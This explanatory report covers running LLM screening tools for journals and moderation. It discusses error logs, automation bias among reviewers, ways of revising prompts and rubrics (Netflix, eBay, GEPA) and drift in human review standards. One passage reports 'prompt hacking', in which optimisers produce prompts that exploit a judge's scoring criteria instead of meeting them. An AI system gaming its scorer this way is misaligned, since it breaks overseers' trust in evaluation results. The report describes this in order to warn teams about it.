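| Past discoveries decide where people look next | Yes, if the team moves its audit hours to the categories with the most logged errors |
| The record contains only counts | No, if the team divides errors by the number of exposed items |
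| Whoever looks finds problems at the true rate | Doubtful, because reviewers overlook some errors |

A crime in the urn model brings more patrols to the same area, whereas a logged false flag usually leads to a fix that makes the tool flag fewer items of that kind. Once a journal has exempted theoretical papers from the data check, for example, no reviewer will notice the occasional "theoretical" paper that does have data. Screening is therefore likely to end up with exemptions that nobody revisits, rather than runaway growth in one category. Reserving some audits for exempted items would help reviewers find those that should have been checked.

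### When reviewers have already seen the verdict

An error may go unlogged even when someone reviews the item, because the reviewer has usually seen the tool's verdict first. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it. If the invented organisation's reviewers upheld one false flag in five, the log would contain 388 false flags instead of 485, and the tool's precision would appear to be 49% instead of 36%. If reviewers deferred to the tool in the same way when auditing passed items, some of its misses would also go unlogged.

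*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers on how AI suggestions change people's labels. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York using 20 possible themes, and a majority vote decided which themes applied. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, even when they were told that the suggestions came from AI. The number of quotes labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

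The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons. Some of the change in the labels may have been an improvement, because a suggestion can remind a person of a theme they had overlooked. The task was also deliberately subjective, had no independent right answer, and was meant for people without special training. But the experiment shows that agreement between a tool and reviewers who have seen its output is a poor measure of the tool's accuracy. Agreement among the reviewers can also mislead, because all five workers were far more likely to settle on GPT-4's labels when the screen had already highlighted them.

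In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures were labelled as AI output, but the researchers had written them to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the task's rules. If the same pattern held in screening, reviewers would miss many of the errors that depend on what the standard means, which are the ones a team most needs in its log.

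In a study by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If a log requires a written reason for an override but only one click for a confirmation, reviewers have an incentive to confirm. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort. The study also found that people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and that a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

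Expertise helps reviewers resist automation bias, but perhaps not enough. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial of this bias among physicians. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. The advice was error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

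*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older kind of experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the later ones, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Neither this study nor the physician trial shows how often reviewers make errors with a deployed tool, because the researchers planted the wrong suggestions.

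Evidence from ordinary work is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation. The researchers could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of specialists who hadn't received one, and took this as strong evidence against copying. However, they tested whether the notes differed overall, not whether specialists caught the chatbot's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. A team therefore has to measure the effect on its own reviewers rather than rely on a figure from another experiment.

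Blind review makes that possible. For a random share of items, the reviewer decides without seeing the tool's verdict, probability, reason or highlighted passages. The queue must mix flagged and passed items, or reviewers could know that every item had been flagged. The team then compares blind and ordinary decisions on flagged items. If ordinary reviewers uphold 49% of flags and blind reviewers uphold 36%, the 13-point difference is an estimate of how much seeing the verdict sways reviewers. If one flag in ten goes to blind review, a month's 75 blind decisions would give the 36% figure a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the team would need a few months of data for a firm answer.

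It takes less work to have the reviewer enter a verdict, see the tool's, and then enter a second verdict if they wish. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make the AI's answer easy to check. A highlighted passage that the reviewer can verify in seconds may therefore be safer than a fluent written explanation. If the log stores both verdicts, the team can use the first to measure the tool and the second to decide what happens to the item. The second may well be better, because the tool sometimes finds a passage that the reviewer missed. None of this helps if the reviewers' own standard has shifted, because they apply the shifted standard even when they can't see the tool's verdict.

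### Appeals and complaints

Appeals and complaints can reveal errors that the flags and audits have not. An author may appeal when a journal sends a manuscript back. Appeals are especially useful for finding false flags that a reviewer upheld, which cannot appear in the override log because the reviewer agreed with the tool. A reader may complain about an article that should not have passed, and complaints mostly concern such misses.

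The closest parallel in the policing model is a crime that residents report when no officer is present. Such reports reduce the runaway effect but do not remove it. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 20%, and reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the quieter area 27% of the patrols, although it has 33% of the crime. With discovered crimes alone, its share of patrols would approach zero. This calculation optimistically assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues point out that real reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

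People probably challenge screening decisions just as unevenly. An experienced author may appeal where a first-time author gives up, and a widely read article has more readers who might complain. Authors have no reason to appeal when the tool wrongly passes their work, so a team that receives many appeals and few complaints is pushed further towards leniency. Nobody knows how likely a given error is to lead to an appeal or complaint, so the team cannot weight these cases as it weights an audit sample, or tell whether ten complaints in a month represent 12 misses or 200.

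Complaints are more useful as leads, so the team should keep them out of the audit counts and use them to look for similar items. For example, a complaint that one trial was registered too late is a good reason to read a random sample of the other trial reports that the tool passed.

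## How does an error pattern become a new prompt or rule?

After a team finds a recurring error and its likely cause, it has to choose a change, and almost any change will also apply to items the tool already handled well. In the month when the publisher logged 60 errors, the tool wrongly flagged 24 theoretical papers for lacking a data statement. If the team adds a sentence to the prompt to prevent those false flags, the model will receive it with every later manuscript, including trial reports and surveys.

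### Five kinds of edit

| Edit | Example for the theoretical papers | Other verdicts it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified instruction | Tell the model that papers without data need no statement | Any, though mostly on papers that resemble the exempt ones |
| Added example | Show the model a theoretical paper with the verdict "acceptable" | Any, and it is hard to predict which |
| Hard rule | Skip the check when the author has ticked "no data" | Only papers with the box ticked |
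| Moved threshold | Flag at a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 | Every paper between 0.5 and 0.6, whatever its subject |
| Retrieved past cases | Add the most similar earlier decisions to the prompt for each paper | Papers that resemble a stored case |

The hard rule is the most predictable of these. Before releasing it, the team can run it on last month's submissions and list every manuscript it would exempt. hamel.dev recommends using ordinary code wherever an objective condition can settle the question and keeping language models for checks that need judgement. But a rule can't detect exceptions, such as an author who ticked "no data" by mistake. Rules also suit some standards badly. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a study of filters that people write for their own social media, cites earlier research in which users struggled to turn vague preferences into working keyword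 rules.

Moving the threshold is the easiest edit, but it is usually a poor response to a single category of error. Suppose the organisation that screens 10,000 items a month wants to catch more of the 30 breaches it misses. Twenty of these are among the 745 items that scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to flag all 745 would raise sensitivity from 90% to 97%, but reviewers would have to read 1,500 items instead of 755, and precision would fall from 36% to 19%. Reviewers would see about 36 more false flags for each extra breach caught. A lower threshold makes sense if the team has decided it is missing too many breaches of every kind. If most of the 20 misses are late trial registrations, a better instruction about registration dates might catch them with far fewer false flags.

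The effects of instructions and examples are harder to limit, because the model reads the whole prompt for every item. The model may also learn more from an example than the team intended. If the prompt's only example of an acceptable paper without a data statement is a short mathematics paper, the model may become more lenient towards short papers or mathematics papers. Wang and colleagues note that the choice and order of examples can change a model's performance considerably. They limit each filter to four examples, because more would make the prompt harder to understand and bring little improvement.

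With retrieval, software searches the log for the decisions most similar to the new item and adds only those to the prompt, instead of including every example every time. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, suggest retrieval as a future addition to a checking system they built at Netflix, so they have no results for it. Each stored case affects fewer items than an example in the main prompt would, but the prompt now changes whenever the log does, and one wrong override in the log could cause errors on every similar item.

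A team can also limit side effects by using a separate judge for each type of failure. hamel.dev recommends this partly because a focused judge is easier to align with human labels. If the data check and the ethics check are separate requests to the model, rewording one cannot change the verdicts of the other. However, running more requests on each manuscript costs more.

### From seven misses to a worded rule

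Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, show each step between an error category and the text meant to fix it. The model's task was to mark disease names in medical abstracts, following guidelines that experts had written for human annotators. This isn't screening, but the two kinds of error are the same. The model marks a phrase it should have left alone, or misses one it should have marked.

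GPT-5 first annotated ten abstracts that already had reference labels. Software then grouped the discrepancies by GPT-5's label and the correct label, and selected the largest group. In one of the three datasets, the largest group was seven phrases that GPT-5 hadn't marked at all but should have labeled DiseaseClass, a category for more general disease terms.

The model then compared the seven misses with phrases it had marked correctly under the same guidelines. The correct ones tended to be in sentences that defined something as a disorder, while the missed ones tended to be in lists of a patient's or syndrome's features, such as anaemia, lymphadenopathy and rash. The model seemed to have classified these as only symptoms and so left them unmarked.

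Next, the model turned this explanation into a single principle of a fixed form:

- **If** a phrase names a clinical condition and appears in a list of features,
- **then** mark it, and the other conditions in the list, as DiseaseClass,
- **except** when it only modifies another noun, such as a gene, or is a bare general term.

Finally, the model wrote the principle into the guidelines as a new numbered rule. The rule included phrases that signal such a list, such as "patients with" and "characterized by", and terms to leave alone, such as "symptoms". The request for this step also included correctly marked phrases, with an instruction not to make changes that would reverse those markings.

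After the revision, misses fell from seven to one, but GPT-5 also began to mark some phrases that it should have left alone. One of the new errors is in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation" in the liver and other organs. That sentence contains one of the phrases that the new rule lists as a signal.

More surprisingly, the revision also seems to have affected labels outside its scope. The new rule included a note that it did not change how to label specific diseases or modifiers, yet five errors in which GPT-5 had labelled a specific disease as a modifier disappeared in the same round. Some of this improvement could be ordinary variation between runs, but a note that limits a rule to one category does not guarantee that the model's other labels will stay the same.

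The fall from seven misses to one also overstates the improvement, because the model wrote the rule from the same ten abstracts. Kim and colleagues tested the finished guidelines on 100 other abstracts from each of three datasets, with three models. F1 rose by only 0.01 to 0.03, and none of the gains for one model, DeepSeek, was statistically significant. In the dataset with the seven misses, GPT-5's F1 was 0.46 with a minimal prompt, 0.73 with the experts' original guidelines and 0.76 with the revised ones. This fits the earlier guess that most of the gain in abstract screening comes from replacing a minimal prompt with a decent one.

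The same form works for the theoretical papers. The rule could be "If a manuscript neither collects nor analyses data, do not flag a missing data availability statement, except when it reports the results of a simulation." Exempting all theoretical papers would be riskier, because some contain simulations and others reanalyse published data, and the journal may want statements for both. To find such exceptions, the team should compare the 24 false flags with similar papers that the tool flagged correctly, because a careless exemption would remove those correct flags. Kim and colleagues compared misses with correctly marked phrases, which helps to explain a miss but gives little warning of new false flags.

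### Netflix's tuning on reasons as well as verdicts

Many automatic methods repeat steps like these without a person choosing the category. The version in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) splits 100 to 300 labelled examples into two halves. It runs the current prompt on one half and gives the examples that prompt got wrong to a model, which proposes new prompts. It then uses the other half to choose the best of these. After at most three rounds, it tests the chosen prompt once on separate examples.

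Netflix's method, Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning, adds a check on the reasons for a verdict. It screens short explanations of why Netflix is recommending a title, for example that a film is a funny holiday romance like one the viewer has watched. During the experiments, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week. Netflix used three judges, one for each condition an explanation had to meet. Each judge had its own rubric, the part of the prompt that defines a pass and a fail, and tuning changed only the rubric.

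The company began with about 900 labelled explanations. People had marked 54% of them as failures and written down what was wrong with each failure. The company's writing experts had made up some of the explanations to illustrate known faults, a model had written others as borderline cases, and the rest came from the system that generates the explanations. Failures are much rarer in real output, so a realistic mix would have contained few to learn from.

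The tuning then works as follows:

1. The judge applies the current rubric to the training and validation examples, giving a verdict and a reason for each.
2. If the rubric has the best validation score so far, the system saves it. If every measure is already good enough, tuning stops.
3. The system collects the training examples on which the judge's verdict differs from the human one.
4. It also takes the examples that both the judge and the person failed. A second model, the meta-judge, compares the two reasons, and the system collects the examples on which they don't match.
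5. Another model reads both sets of errors and rewrites the rubric, and the process starts again.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the saved rubric, which may not be the latest one.

The fourth step matters because the tool can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a reviewer rejects a manuscript because its ethics approval covers a different study, while the tool flags it because it missed the approval. Both verdicts are "breach", so a log of overrides would not show the tool's mistake. But the tool would probably pass the next manuscript with an irrelevant approval if it found the document. At Netflix, wrong reasons also did direct damage, because the model that wrote the explanation received the judge's reason as its instruction for the next draft.

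To choose among rubrics, Kong and colleagues combine three measures into one score. They treat a good explanation as the positive result, so their "specificity" corresponds to sensitivity in screening, and their "recall" to specificity. In screening terms:

score = 3 × sensitivity + specificity + reasoning agreement

Reasoning agreement is the share of explanations failed by a person that the judge rejects for the same reason. The meta-judge decides whether the two reasons match. The researchers had people check 300 pairs of reasons, and the meta-judge agreed with them 98.6% of the time. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two short reasons is much easier than judging an explanation, so this doesn't mean that the judges are nearly as accurate.

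The researchers compared their method with an otherwise identical one that learned only from wrong verdicts. They ran both eight times for each condition, reshuffling the examples into training, validation and test sets each time:

| Condition | Tuning on verdicts only | Tuning on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller gain in sensitivity | Larger gain in sensitivity, but the judge rejected more good explanations |
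| 2 | Little room to improve | No clear difference from the other method |
| 3 | Sensitivity and reasoning agreement collapsed in every round | Both improved, and specificity rose slightly |

On the third condition, every rubric the verdict-only method wrote was much worse than the original. The system had saved the original, so it returned essentially that version and did no harm. A loop that always kept its latest revision would have released one of the bad rubrics.

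Kong and colleagues don't explain the collapse. Perhaps most of the wrong verdicts were cases where the judge had rejected a good explanation. A model given only those cases would loosen the rubric, much as a team that sees only false flags loosens its tool. The failures with mismatched reasons would have given the model examples of real failures.

The score partly explains the loss on the first condition. Suppose tuning raises sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.86 and reasoning agreement from 0.70 to 0.75, but lowers specificity from 0.92 to 0.80. The score rises from 4.02 to 4.13, so the system selects the new rubric. This may suit Netflix, where a rejected explanation goes back to the model for up to three more drafts, and viewers lose little if none of them passes. In the invented organisation, with 300 breaches among 10,000 items, the same change would catch 18 more breaches but give reviewers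 1,164 more false flags to read. A team that borrows the method should choose weights that reflect how much harm each type of error does, or set a minimum specificity and reject any rubric that falls below it.

The evidence for tuning on reasons is promising but narrow. The eight runs reshuffled the same set of texts, so they are less independent than eight new datasets. Netflix has not published the three conditions or named its models, and Kong and colleagues did not compare their method with general-purpose optimisers. They intend the tuning to restart when a weekly check finds that a judge's ratings have drifted from those of human raters, but that never happened during the experiment.

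### Patching one part of the prompt

Netflix's method may rewrite a whole rubric to correct a few errors. *Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes a system at eBay that restricts each edit to one part of the prompt. The system summarizes the evidence in disputes between buyers and sellers. A summary may mix up the buyer and the seller, for instance, or have a title that doesn't reflect the reason for the dispute.

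The prompt's instructions fall into nine categories, including who did what, the order of events, and the handling of names and amounts. Fixed checks, called guardrails, look for known faults in each summary. When a summary fails a check, the system looks up the fault in a table that links it to a category. If a summary reverses the buyer and seller, for example, the table links that fault to the instructions on who did what. The system replaces only those instructions, using wording from a library of approved instructions, and saves the result as a new version. The new version has to pass checks on format and policy before the system tries it on real cases. The system also records the fault that prompted each change, so people can later trace why a sentence is in the prompt.

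Sundar and Morabia compared seven versions of the system on the same 600 cases. These four are the most relevant:

| Version | Disputes won | Summaries with a flagged issue |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| Prompt revised by hand | 37.2% | 14.2% |
| Local patches guided by human feedback | 40.5% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 45.7% | 5.2% |

The 2.5-point gain from revising the prompt by hand was small enough to be due to chance. The full system gained 11 points, but it combined local patches with an automated judge and a router that learned which version of the prompt to use for each case. The third row is a better test of the patches because that version had no judge or router. The patches seem to have helped most with flagged issues, which they more than halved, whereas revision by hand barely reduced them.

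There are reasons for caution. The researchers work for eBay, and the comparison was not a randomised trial, as they point out. They don't make clear how the same dispute could be won or lost under seven different versions, when a real dispute would normally be decided once. The paper also gives few details about how people revised the prompt by hand, so the baseline may have been weak.

Wang and colleagues use a similar restriction to keep people in charge of the edits. A filter in their system consists of a general description, a list of what to catch, a list of what to leave alone, and the four examples. When the user corrects some mistakes, the system looks for a common pattern and asks the user to check it. It then finds the most relevant list entry, has a model propose new wordings for that entry alone, and lets the user choose one. In an experiment with 16 people, all of them preferred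 this to a fully automatic optimiser for revising an existing filter, and the two methods performed about equally well. The participants were filtering content to their own taste, so they could settle doubtful cases themselves, whereas journal reviewers have to apply a shared standard and might disagree about which wording is right.

Local patches are easier to read, explain and undo. But the five errors that disappeared in the disease study suggest that a local patch can still have wider effects, because the model processes it together with the rest of the prompt.

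### Automatic rewriting and editing by hand

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is an optimiser that learns from written feedback as well as scores and is designed to work with few examples. It runs a prompt on a small batch of cases and gives a model the full record, including inputs, reasoning, scores and any comments, such as a reviewer's explanation of an override. The model tries to work out which instructions caused the failures and rewrites them. If the new prompt does better on the batch, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set. GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next from a pool of prompts that each do best on at least one validation case, so a prompt that is mediocre overall but good with supplementary files can still contribute. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points with this selection method, compared with 6.1 points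 when it always revised the prompt with the best average. Kong and colleagues describe their own method as a simpler relative of GEPA that optimises a single score.

GEPA produced large gains across six tasks, raising the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 with Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model. The prompts also seem useful beyond the model they were written for, because those written for Qwen raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. However, the gains varied by task. Qwen's score rose by 20 points on questions that require several documents, but by less than two on following precise instructions. None of the six tasks involved screening against a disputed human standard, and both models are now old.

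An optimiser improves whatever the team measures, which may not be what the team wants. *PrefPO* (2026) calls it prompt hacking when an optimiser produces a prompt that exploits the scoring criteria instead of meeting them. A judge model found signs of this in 85.8% of the prompts from an optimiser called TextGrad and 37.2% of those from the paper's own method. Both figures depend on that model's ratings, but even the lower one is high enough to justify reading an optimised prompt before using it. The optimised prompt also depends on who or what scores the answers. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), automatic optimisation improved answers to legal questions in every area of law, jurisdiction and language tested. But when the judge that scored the answers was strict, the prompts became restrictive and tied to particular cases, and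 were prone to overfitting, which means doing well on the examples used for tuning and worse on new ones. A screening prompt tuned to one unusually strict reviewer could have the same problems.

hamel.dev makes a practical case for starting by hand. Writing a prompt forces people to state their requirements, and they often discover that they had never agreed on them. An optimiser can reduce the errors that the team has already labelled, but it can't discover new kinds. If a team starts tuning too early, it may also overlook problems that no wording will solve, such as a missing file or a wrong label. hamel.dev therefore recommends inspecting some disagreements by hand first, with a model suggesting edits from the reviewer's notes, and saving optimisers for the final improvements.

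At Netflix, people in the weekly reviews kept finding new errors that the agreement scores did not reveal. Some explanations met all three conditions but still read oddly. Others compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultures. Experts had to revise the guidelines before automatic tuning could address such cases.

Few studies directly compare automatic and manual revision, and their results disagree. At eBay, the automatic system did much better than revision by hand. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) reported the reverse in an earlier study of disease names, using GPT-4o. F1 was 0.46 with the original guidelines, 0.50 after the model revised them, and 0.58 after a human expert revised them with the help of the model's error report. The expert's advantage may be smaller with newer models.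 In the 2026 study, two rounds of automatic revision with GPT-5 on one dataset cost about $4 and took 28 minutes. But automatic revision still needs reference labels, which take far more expert time than the rewriting.

For a screening team, the most sensible approach is probably to have people who have read the errors write the prompt and exceptions, then use automatic tuning once the labels are reliable. With either method, the team still needs to check every category separately. In the GPT-4o study, the expert's revision raised the overall score and more than doubled F1 for disease names used as modifiers, from 0.22 to 0.51, but it cut F1 from 0.42 to 0.07 for phrases that combine several diseases, such as "breast and ovarian cancer".

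## How does reviewer guidance change, and can the human standard drift with the tool?

When reviewers disagree about a rule, the journal has to settle the question in its reviewer guidance before a better prompt can help. For example, if half of the reviewers uphold flags on the phrase "data available on request" and the other half override them, the journal first has to decide whether the phrase is acceptable.

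### Labelling, discussing and labelling again

A team can start with a few dozen cases, many of them disputed. Two or more reviewers label every case independently and without seeing the tool's verdict, which could sway them. They then discuss the cases they labelled differently. Some differences are slips, as when one reviewer overlooked a statement at the end of a paper. Others arise because the reviewers read the guidance differently or because it doesn't cover the case. The team agrees on an answer to these and adds it to the guidance, ideally with one example that breaches the rule and one that doesn't. A statement that says only that data are "available on request" might be the breach, and the acceptable example might add that the data contain patient records and name the committee that grants access.

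The reviewers then label a new batch independently, because relabeling the old cases would mostly test whether they remembered the discussion. A new batch also shows whether they were convinced, since a junior reviewer may have deferred to a senior one in the meeting. If they still disagree, they need another round. If they agree, the team trains the other reviewers with the new examples.

Logged cases may not include every kind of breach the guidance has to cover. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at Spotify, describes how the people who label content for online platforms have traditionally tested a policy by inventing scenarios and exploring edge cases. A journal could do the same for a breach it has seen only once.

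Some revisions to reviewer guidance clarify how to apply the standard, while others change the standard itself. Suppose a journal requires authors to tell readers where to find the data, but lets them do so anywhere in the submission. Telling reviewers to accept a statement in the supplement is a clarification, and the reviewers can reasonably agree on it among themselves. But if the journal has required open data from everyone, accepting "available on request" for patient data is a policy change. Whoever owns the standard, perhaps the editor-in-chief, should make that decision.

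The wording of a revision often doesn't show whether it clarifies the standard or changes it. Applying the revision to old cases is a better test. A clarification should mainly affect cases on which reviewers had disagreed. If the revision reverses decisions on which independent reviewers had agreed, it has probably changed the standard. The reviewers may instead have all misunderstood the standard, but only its owner can confirm that, so the owner should see the reversed cases.

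### When editors leave the check to someone else

New guidance makes no difference if reviewers never read it. The best evidence on this comes from Frontiers, the publisher that compared three paper-mill detectors. In 2022, Frontiers gave its handling editors, who manage the peer review of individual manuscripts, access to an AI-supported ethics check that flags manuscripts needing further verification. Either the editor or the editorial office can resolve a flag. Existing editors received an email with instructions and a detailed guidance document, and new editors learned about the check in introductory webinars.

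In *Strategic Insights Into Editor Engagement With AI-Assisted Tools*, a study for the Peer Review Congress (a conference about research on scholarly publishing), Waymouth, Slater and colleagues reported that the share of checks editors resolved fell from 40% to 20% between September 2022 and November 2023. It rose to 25% in early 2024. The researchers describe that rise as not statistically significant, which is surprising with thousands of checks in each period.

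They then surveyed 4,627 editors, of whom 725 (16%) responded. A third of the respondents didn't know that the check existed. The true share of unaware editors could be higher, because people who ignore a publisher's emails about a new check may also ignore its surveys. When editors explained why they had skipped some or all checks, 67% of their responses were that they expected the editorial office to do them. All five researchers worked for Frontiers at the time of the study.

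The study measured who resolved the checks but not whether their decisions were correct. Checks that editors ignored went to the editorial office, so ignoring one didn't necessarily let a bad manuscript through. But a change in who decides can look like a change in the standard. Suppose editors uphold 30% of flags and the office upholds 50%. If the editors' share of the decisions falls from 40% to 20%, the overall rate rises from 42% to 46%, although nobody has become stricter. Logging who made each decision would make this visible.

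### Criteria that change during grading

Even reviewers who know the guidance well may change how they interpret it as they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine professionals who build products with language models. Participants used EvalGen, a system that helps people create automatic checks on a model's output, to evaluate lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets. They chose criteria and marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used their marks to choose among several versions of each check.

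The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

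Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault is a normal part of writing guidance. The change from "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the participants relaxed a requirement to fit what the model tended to produce. One participant also twice failed outputs they didn't believe were bad, to be consistent with earlier grades, so a label in the log may reflect what a reviewer used to think.

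Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if participants had spent longer on the task, because the criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, and new outputs would keep coming. They compare this to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. Teachers can regrade the first essays once the scheme is final. A screening team has usually acted on its early decisions by the time its criteria are final, but it can still relabel those decisions before using them to test the tool.

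Trained reviewers would probably drift less than these participants, who worked alone on a single task without written guidance. The items in screening also come from authors rather than from the tool. But the tool selects which items reviewers see, and that selection may affect their standard.

### What happens when breaches become rarer or more common

People may widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes this effect. In the first experiment, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, shown one at a time, was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. By the end, the second group was calling some dots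 blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements hardly changed.

Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the effect, and neither did asking them to be consistent. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent participants reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When the researchers made blue dots more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer ambiguous dots blue.

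The experiment closest to screening used a mock ethics board. Eighty-four students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which other people had rated as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a natural remedy for itching. A third of the proposals were unethical at first, but for half of the students this share then fell to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

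In later experiments, the direction of the shift depended on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged coloured dots online, both with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. When blue dots became rare, people widened their idea of blue without feedback, as in the original study, but narrowed it with feedback. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they answer "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious.

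The widening has been harder to reproduce in realistic tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 21 medical professionals and 25 novices to identify abnormal blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups narrowed the category if they received feedback, though the professionals narrowed it less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found narrowing with feedback. Without feedback, it found a widening that was not statistically significant. Of the three face-matching studies that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe review, one found widening without feedback, one found a small effect and one found none. They suggest that the effect is weaker when a task has a clearer right answer. If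 so, reviewers deciding whether a reference is irrelevant would be more prone to it than reviewers checking whether a trial has a registration number.

Reviewers seldom receive immediate feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. The lack of immediate feedback makes widening the more relevant risk. But reviewers often know roughly how common breaches are, and Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite studies in which people who expected few targets became more reluctant to report one.

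A screening tool can change the mix of items that reviewers see in either direction. The percentages below come from the invented organisation that screens 10,000 items a month. The last column assumes that its reviewers behave like people judging dots without feedback.

| Change | Share of breaches among the items a reviewer reads | Possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read only flagged items instead of everything | 3% to 36% | Narrower idea of a breach |
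| Authors learn the rules, and breaches fall from 300 to 100 a month | 36% to 15% | Wider |
| Six monthly fixes remove false flags | 36% to 47% | Narrower |
| A reviewer moves from flagged items to auditing passed ones | 36% to 0.3% | Wider |

The second row is the case Levari and colleagues had in mind. If a tool deters breaches, reviewers could start objecting to papers they would once have accepted. The number of upheld flags would then fall by less than the number of real breaches, and the organisation would underestimate its success.

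The last row could distort the estimate of misses. In the stratified audit, each item from the group well below the threshold stood for 50. If one reviewer labelled a single borderline item in that group as a breach, the tool's estimated sensitivity would fall from 93% to 79%, so it is worth having a second person confirm every miss an audit finds. Mixing the audit items with the flagged ones would also help, because about a quarter of the combined queue would be breaches and reviewers wouldn't spend hours reading only acceptable papers.

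No published study seems to have tested whether this happens to content moderators or journal staff when a tool changes their workload. The closest work concerns firms that pay people to label data and mix in items with known answers to give them feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that the mix of these test items can change how common the target seems, even if the ordinary items stay the same. Training reviewers on a set with many breaches or hardly any could shift their standard before they start work. There is also no proven remedy. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert, one of the researchers behind the dot experiments, said that being aware of the problem wasn't enough to prevent it and that nobody yet knew what would.

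### One text for the reviewers and the tool

The reviewers and the tool can also drift together if both follow the same text. In older automated moderation, people label many examples according to written guidelines, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. With "policy as prompt", the policy goes into a language model's prompt, so a revision takes effect as soon as someone saves it. OpenAI's policy experts worked this way with GPT-4 in 2023. At Netflix the connection is less direct, because a change in the experts' guidelines can reach the judges' rubrics through new labels and automatic tuning.

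If the reviewers and the tool share a text, they get each new exception on the same day, and nobody has to keep two documents consistent. But the reviewers and the tool may still interpret the text differently. Palla and colleagues regard the prompt as a separate document from the policy that people read, because the prompt also has to work for a model. They tested several rewordings with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on playlist requests that moderators had labelled. One version changed only the punctuation and another shortened the text. The model was right about 79% of the time with each of these two versions, but its verdicts differed on some requests.

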